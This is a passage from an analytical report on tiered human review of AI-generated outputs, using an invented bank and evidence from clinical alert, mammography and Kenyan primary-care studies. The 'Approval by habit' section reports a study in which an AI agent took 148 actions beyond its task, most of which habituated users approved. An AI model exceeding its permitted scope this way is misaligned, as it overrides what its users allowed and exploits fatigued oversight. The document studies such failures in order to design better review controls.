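The bank should also use escalations to check whether the tier is right. A trigger is working well if specialists change a third of the replies it sends them, but if a third of all complaint replies need a specialist, the bank has probably put the use case in the wrong tier or given it to the wrong model. The bank should also compare estimated error rates with actual ones. If drafts with an estimated p of 10% prove wrong only 2% of the time, reviewers are spending hours on drafts that don't need escalation.

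The bank gets no such feedback on replies that went out unread, so if it wrongly estimates that one kind of complaint is safe, it will stop collecting the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues address this by treating kinds of case with little evidence as riskier than they appear, which sends more of them to reviewers. Checking a random sample of unread replies is a simpler solution. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which concerns content moderation, warns that setting aside a fixed part of reviewers' time for labelling can waste that time when the number of incoming cases fluctuates. The bank could draw the sample daily but let reviewers finish checking it on quieter days.

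### Errors that never trigger

A confidence threshold won't catch errors that a model makes with consistent confidence. *HACK* (2025) found that when models gave a wrong answer despite knowing the right one, 9% to 43% of these hallucinations came with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some such errors recur across different settings, so they aren't random mistakes that a retry would fix. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted when the researchers generated ten more answers. Checking whether the answers agreed then separated right from wrong barely better than chance. That test used small models, and larger ones may do better, but the BNY study found the same weakness in models up to GPT-5.4.

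Suppose the model was confident in 30 of the bank's 80 wrong replies each month, perhaps because it had learned an outdated rule about disputed payments. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 2.5% would send more work to reviewers but catch none of the 30. The bank needs checks that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as citations, fixed triggers and random samples. When a sample reveals a confident error, the bank should search for other replies on the same subject, because the model has probably repeated it.

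### Approval by habit

An escalation rule can also send the right action to a person who then approves it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote standing rules for an AI agent, including which actions it should ask about first. Under those rules, 148 actions that exceeded the agent's task went through. Of these, 15 ran automatically, and the users approved the other 133 when the agent asked. Some users may not have recognised the overreach.

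Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described approval fatigue, especially under time pressure. The study therefore warns against systems that use past approvals to decide what to ask about. If the bank trained its classifier on the verdicts of a manager who approves everything, the classifier would learn to classify her cases as safe.

These studies are about software users, but senior staff in a bank may be even more prone to the habit. They have less time for each case, know less about the file, and usually see a draft that a capable colleague has already approved. The problem can also go unnoticed, because overloaded reviewers can start working by reflex long before any specific failure gets through (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

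The bank can make it harder for the senior decision-maker to approve a draft without scrutiny by having the reviewer ask her a specific question, such as "Did we promise this customer a refund in March?", instead of asking for her approval. The reviewer should include the relevant pages but no recommended answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing overseers for their expertise and excluding anyone who benefits from approval. That would rule out a complaints manager whose bonus depends on how fast her department closes cases.

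The bank should plant errors among escalated cases too, and give senior staff their results. It may find that a lending specialist catches far more of them than the executive above her. If so, the specialist should receive the cases and have the authority to decide them.

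## Evidence on whether tiered controls reduce harm

The invented bank's tiers require about 417 hours of review a month, compared with 3,125 hours for checking everything, but saving time doesn't show that customers come to less harm. The bank could test whether they do by randomly dividing its branches into two groups with the same language models and the same number of review hours. One group would follow the tiers, and the other would spread its hours evenly over all outputs. The bank would then count the customers in each group who lost money or a loan because of an error.

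If a bank compared a tiered group with another group and only one of them used AI, any benefit might come from the model rather than the tiers. If the tiered group had more review hours, the extra checking might explain the result. Counting only the drafts that reviewers rejected would show how active they were, but not whether anyone was better off. A bank that adopts tiers to save time could also test whether fewer review hours, concentrated on the riskiest outputs, lead to no more harm than checking everything in full.

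The studies closest to this design are medical, and none fully matches it. Only two involve a language model.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly, the hospital's software can warn her before the order goes through. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to detect interactions. One centre displayed alerts differently according to severity and blocked the order outright for the most severe ones. The other made no such distinction. The logs for the year from February 2004 contained 71,350 alerts, and doctors complied with these shares of them:

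| Alerts | Tiered centre | Untiered centre |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% compliance rate is weak evidence that doctors paid attention to the alerts, because a doctor who can't place an order complies whether or not she has read the alert. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence, and doctors at the tiered centre heeded nearly three times as many of them as doctors at the untiered centre. Doctors at the untiered centre also overrode about two thirds of the most severe alerts, which is a poor result for a uniform rule.

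Both centres used the same detection service, so this study separates the effect of tiers from the effect of the software better than the later work on AI does. But it compares only two centres, so the gap in compliance could come from some other difference between them, such as training or the mix of patients, no matter how many alerts were logged. Higher compliance also doesn't necessarily make patients safer, since a doctor who obeys a false alarm may withhold a drug that the patient needs.

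A Dutch trial comes closer to measuring harm. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues had nine intensive care units switch, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. The trial included 9,887 patients between September 2018 and September 2019. Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations without the new software and 26.2 with it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

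This result supports the idea that people check serious cases better when they see fewer trivial ones, but it isn't a pure test. Five of the units already had interaction alerts, so the switch removed the less important ones. The other four apparently had none, so part of the 12% may come from having alerts at all. The main outcome also counted only high-risk combinations, so it can't show whether patients received more of the milder ones once the warnings about them stopped. Not every high-risk combination injures a patient, because doctors sometimes give one deliberately and monitor the effects.

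People may disregard a case even when it is in the top tier. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts from 2019 to 2021. Nearly half of the alerts were for one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable. Doctors had learned to override top-tier alerts because so many were false alarms.

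Prescribers accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations. They evidently took rare, specific objections from a colleague more seriously than frequent automatic ones. If the invented bank's triggers marked 1,000 complaint drafts a month as urgent and specialists changed almost none of them, the bank should expect its staff to start ignoring the mark.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

European breast screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, a uniform rule of independent review. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a tiered alternative. An AI system that analyses images, not text, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

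Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report what the radiologists found among nearly 106,000 women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the later counts of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening:

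| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

In a trial of AI-supported mammography screening, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. Interval cancers are the best measure of harm here, because they include the cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new method if it raised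 the rate by no more than 20%. The top of the confidence interval is just within that limit, but the confidence interval also includes 1, so the result doesn't show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Most of the improvement came from finding 76 more cancers at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives later, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Reassuringly, the lowest grade of in situ cancer, which hasn't grown into the surrounding tissue, did not become more common. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, with 100 cases compared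 with 67 without AI. Longer follow-up would be needed to tell whether the extra detection saves lives or leads to unnecessary treatment.

We can't tell from MASAI how much of this is due to tiering, because the AI did two jobs. It decided how many radiologists would read each examination, and it marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. No group had sorting without marks, or marks with two readers for every examination. Hernström and colleagues discuss an earlier Spanish study in which two radiologists read every examination with AI support. On mammograms, they found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in a historical group without AI. That study had no tiers and didn't reduce the number of readings, which suggests that the extra cancers found in MASAI were due more to the detection support than to the sorting. The sorting reduced the radiologists' work, apparently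 without cancelling the gain in detection.

The scores may also have changed how carefully radiologists looked. The researchers showed them the score so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss less on high-risk ones. Radiologists saw the marks only after finishing their own reading. At the invented bank, telling a reviewer that a complaint draft is high-risk might similarly make her more careful, if she forms her own view before seeing the problems the model flagged. But a "low-risk" label could make her careless.

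The radiologists were instructed to recall women with AI scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. They were specialists, most of whom read thousands of examinations a year, so a bank shouldn't assume that its own reviewers would resist a model's advice as well as they did.

Everyone in MASAI had at least one human reader, so its lowest tier was not direct use. A Spanish trial let AI exclude low-risk examinations from human reading. In this paired trial, every examination went through both the old and new methods. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the new method reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% among 31,301 women and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. However, the recall rate rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit. As in MASAI,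 the AI also helped radiologists read the remaining images, so the higher detection rate isn't evidence that the exclusions alone help.

Both trials sorted cases by the AI's estimate of how likely cancer was. This sorting is therefore more like the bank's threshold for escalating doubtful complaint drafts than its tiers, which depend on the harm an error would do. The researchers could also check the sorting against biopsies and later diagnoses, but a bank has no equivalent check for a letter that gives a false reason.

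### Coloured alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during a visit and grade each stage green, yellow or red. Green means no concerns, yellow shows a bell that the officer may open, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision. Here a model checks people's work, the reverse of the invented bank, but the colours allocate attention in much the same way as tiers do.

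*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025, though the two groups it describes add up to 39,579. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the decision support tool. For the others, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. Independent physicians, who didn't know which group a visit belonged to, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

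After a month to get used to the tool, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one fewer visit with a treatment error for about every 14 visits. But the physicians judged written records, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. By the end, clinicians with the tool wrote about 600 characters a visit, compared with 490 for those without it. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

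The patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Around 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

Getting clinicians to heed the alerts took a lot of work. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, even though only the AI group could see the alerts. Penda made the tool faster, so that advice arrived in under three seconds on average, and adjusted the instructions that set the colours. It appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach colleagues, and told individual clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The rate then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other.

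The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which is compatible with no effect, and 13% afterwards. Penda changed the software and the coaching at around the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The coloured alerts had little effect until somebody tracked whether people acted on them.

A later randomised trial in the same network measured harm more directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or having a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. This occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

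After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated failure rate was slightly lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, although the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. An expert panel judged that clinicians with the tool recorded appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans more often, but there was no measurable difference for patients within two weeks.

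Clinicians had no extra incentives to follow the advice this time. A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the advice, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The panel considered 72% of those choices unjustified. Unlike doctors at the teaching hospital, who had good reason to ignore most of the top-tier alerts, clinicians at Penda ignored advice that was usually sound.

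Both studies compare AI with no AI, so neither shows whether three colours work better than one. An earlier version of Penda's tool gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In tests of the later version, too many red alerts quickly made the tool hard to use, and Penda had to make it more lenient about incomplete patient histories. These observations suggest reserving interruptions for serious problems, but they come from software development, not a controlled comparison.

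### What bank losses and government records could show

Banks have sorted their models by materiality for much longer than clinics have used language models. A comparison of losses between banks with strict model controls and banks with looser ones would be hard to interpret, because banks that depend on risky models have the most reason to control them strictly. Strict control could therefore go along with larger losses even if it prevented many others. US supervisors keep most examination findings confidential, so an outsider can often see a loss but not any criticism that preceded it. Very large losses are also rare, so one case such as the London Whale can dominate a year's figures, and a faulty model is seldom the only cause.

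Comparing the years before and after the 2011 US guidance wouldn't help much either, because the guidance reached all large banks at about the same time, while they were still recovering from a financial crisis and adapting to new capital rules. Comparing banks just above and just below the $30 billion in assets mentioned in the 2026 guidance has limits too, because that threshold isn't strict and the guidance excludes generative AI. A bank's losses also leave out most of the harm to its customers, such as the harm to applicants who receive false reasons for a refusal.

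Under Canada's directive on automated decisions, departments publish impact assessments that describe a system and its planned safeguards. These assessments don't record how many applicants later received a wrong decision, so counting assessments would measure only whether departments had done the paperwork.

A better evaluation would compare systems just above and just below the boundary between levels II and III, because only level III requires a human to make the final decision. If the systems above the boundary produced fewer wrong decisions, the human decision could plausibly explain the difference. But a department can move a system below the boundary by earning enough mitigation points for the 15% deduction, so the two groups may also differ in their safeguards or in how much effort went into the questionnaire. Counting successful appeals would also miss wrong decisions that nobody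 challenged.

Even a well-designed trial would need many outputs. Suppose the invented bank sends 500 refusal letters a month, and gives a false reason in 1% of them under a uniform rule and in 0.5% under tiers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it would need about 4,700 letters in each group, which would take nearly 19 months to collect, and a specialist would have to grade every one. If only one in 20 letters with a false reason seriously harms the applicant, and the bank counts only that harm, it would need about 94,000 letters in each group, which would take 31 years to collect.

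The researchers in Kenya faced the same difficulty. Hospital admissions and deaths would have been the most meaningful outcomes, but simulations suggested that detecting a modest change in them would take more than 100,000 patients, and the trial kept its original size. Because of this difficulty, studies of medication software often measure steps that can precede harm. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* lists alert rates, responses to alerts and prescribing errors among their outcomes, as well as injuries and deaths.

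The bank could run a similar trial with planted errors. If reviewers caught half of them under a uniform rule and three quarters under tiers, the bank would need about 58 planted errors in each group to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if only a few reviewers took part, because one unusually careful person could distort the result. The trial would take months instead of decades, but it would only show whether tiers improve checking. The bank would still have to assume that better checking helps applicants.

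The random samples the bank already checks serve a similar purpose to the paired design of the Spanish mammography trial. They show what a uniform rule would have caught, and no one has to wait for a reviewer.

### How tiers can do harm

Outputs in a low tier can still contain many errors. In the first Penda study, physicians found these error rates, depending on the last colour that the model gave to that part of the visit:

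| Part of the visit | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 21% | 35% | 46% |
| Treatment | 34% | 54% | 68% |
| Choice of tests | 31% | 33% | 29% |

The colours ranked visits in the right order for diagnosis and treatment, but gave no useful information about the choice of tests. Even so, treatment was wrong in a third of the visits that got a green tick. The figures include visits where the clinician never saw the colours, so they measure how well the model sorted visits, not whether a green tick made clinicians careless. An institution that sorts outputs with a model should check error rates in every tier, including the one it considers safe.

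The bank's tiers depend on the severity of an error, but errors in a large low tier can still add up to a lot of harm. In the earlier example, two unreviewed meeting summaries a month did serious harm. Ten refusal letters a month were wrong before review, so once reviewers catch eight of them, each tier lets through two serious errors a month. After that, the bank might prevent more harm by reviewing summaries of sensitive meetings than by adding another check to the letters.

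Strict gates may also push work into unapproved tools. An employee who has to wait two days for a reviewer can paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot on her own phone and send what comes back. Suppose that reviewers catch a share c of the errors in approved drafts, that a share d of the drafts moves to unapproved tools with no review, and that those tools make k times as many errors. The gate reduces the number of wrong replies only if

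d < c / (c + k − 1)

If the unapproved tool is just as accurate, k is 1 and the gate always helps, though less than the bank thinks. If reviewers catch half of the errors and the unapproved tool makes three times as many, the limit is 20%. At that limit, the bank's 3,200 drafts from the approved tool would still contain 32 wrong replies after review, and the 800 from the unapproved tool would contain 48. The total of 80 is the same as with no gate. A higher error rate is plausible because a chatbot on someone's phone has no access to the customer's account. The formula also leaves out the harm from sending private data to a company that has no contract with the bank.

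This is a reason to be careful with any strict gate, and a uniform rule puts one on everything. Tiers should give staff less reason to avoid the approved tools for routine work, but they will still be tempted to avoid them for complaint replies. The bank can check for this by comparing the number of replies it sends with the number of drafts in the approved system. If it tightens a gate and drafts fall by a fifth while replies stay level, staff are either writing more replies themselves or using another tool. Asking them without threatening punishment is probably the quickest way to find out which.

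People can also bypass a gate without meaning to. Some of Penda's clinicians were used to writing up visits afterwards, so a patient might already have collected her medicine before the prescription reached the model. Penda had to coach them to write their notes during the visit. At the bank, an employee might tell a customer on the phone what the reply will say before anyone has reviewed the draft, and a later correction would look like a broken promise.

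Finally, checks cause delay. In the first Penda study, the typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 minutes for those without it. Over Penda's roughly 1,000 daily visits, the extra 3.4 minutes would add up to 57 hours a day. Most of the extra time went into visits with many alerts, where clinicians were presumably fixing problems. The later trial found a median visit length of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may shrink as people get used to a tool, or because they pay less attention to it.

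Tiers concentrate delay on the cases that most need checking, which are often the ones where delay does the most harm. An applicant who waits an extra week for an accurate refusal letter loses a week in which she could have applied elsewhere. But uniform checking may delay her letter even longer, because it would wait in the same queue as 20,000 meeting summaries. In the MASAI trial, sorting examinations by risk removed more than 48,000 readings, which could shorten the wait for everyone, but the published results on cancers and workload don't show whether it did.

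### How closely each study tests tiering

The table starts with the studies that come closest to comparing tiered with uniform control:

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | What it shows about tiering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Alerts for high-risk drug combinations only, against each unit's previous practice | 12% fewer high-risk combinations given | Fewer, better-chosen alerts can change what patients receive; some units previously had no alerts |
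| Paterno and colleagues | Tiered against untiered drug alerts at two centres | Compliance of 29% against 10% | Tiers may improve attention; other differences between the centres could explain the gap, and nobody measured harm |
| MASAI (Hernström and colleagues; Gommers and colleagues) | One or two readers by AI score, plus AI marks, against two readers without AI | 44% fewer readings, 29% more cancers found, no more than 18% more interval cancers at the upper limit | A tiered system with AI can save work without a large increase in missed cancers; the effect of tiers alone is unknown |
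| Spanish mammography trial (OncoDaily) | No human reading of low-risk images, plus AI support, against standard reading | 63.6% less work, more cancers found, more women recalled | Direct use in the lowest tier may be workable, but this version exceeded its limit on recalls |
| First Penda study (Korom and colleagues) | Coloured AI alerts against no AI | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors; no clear change in how patients felt | Alerts worked better after coaching and follow-up; the study had no untiered AI group |
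| Later Penda trial (Agweyu and colleagues) | Coloured AI alerts against no AI | No clear change in treatment failure | Clinicians often passed over sound red alerts; the trial had no untiered AI group |
| *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* | None; a record of "very severe" alerts at one hospital | Prescribers overrode 88.2% | A top tier full of false alarms doesn't hold people's attention |
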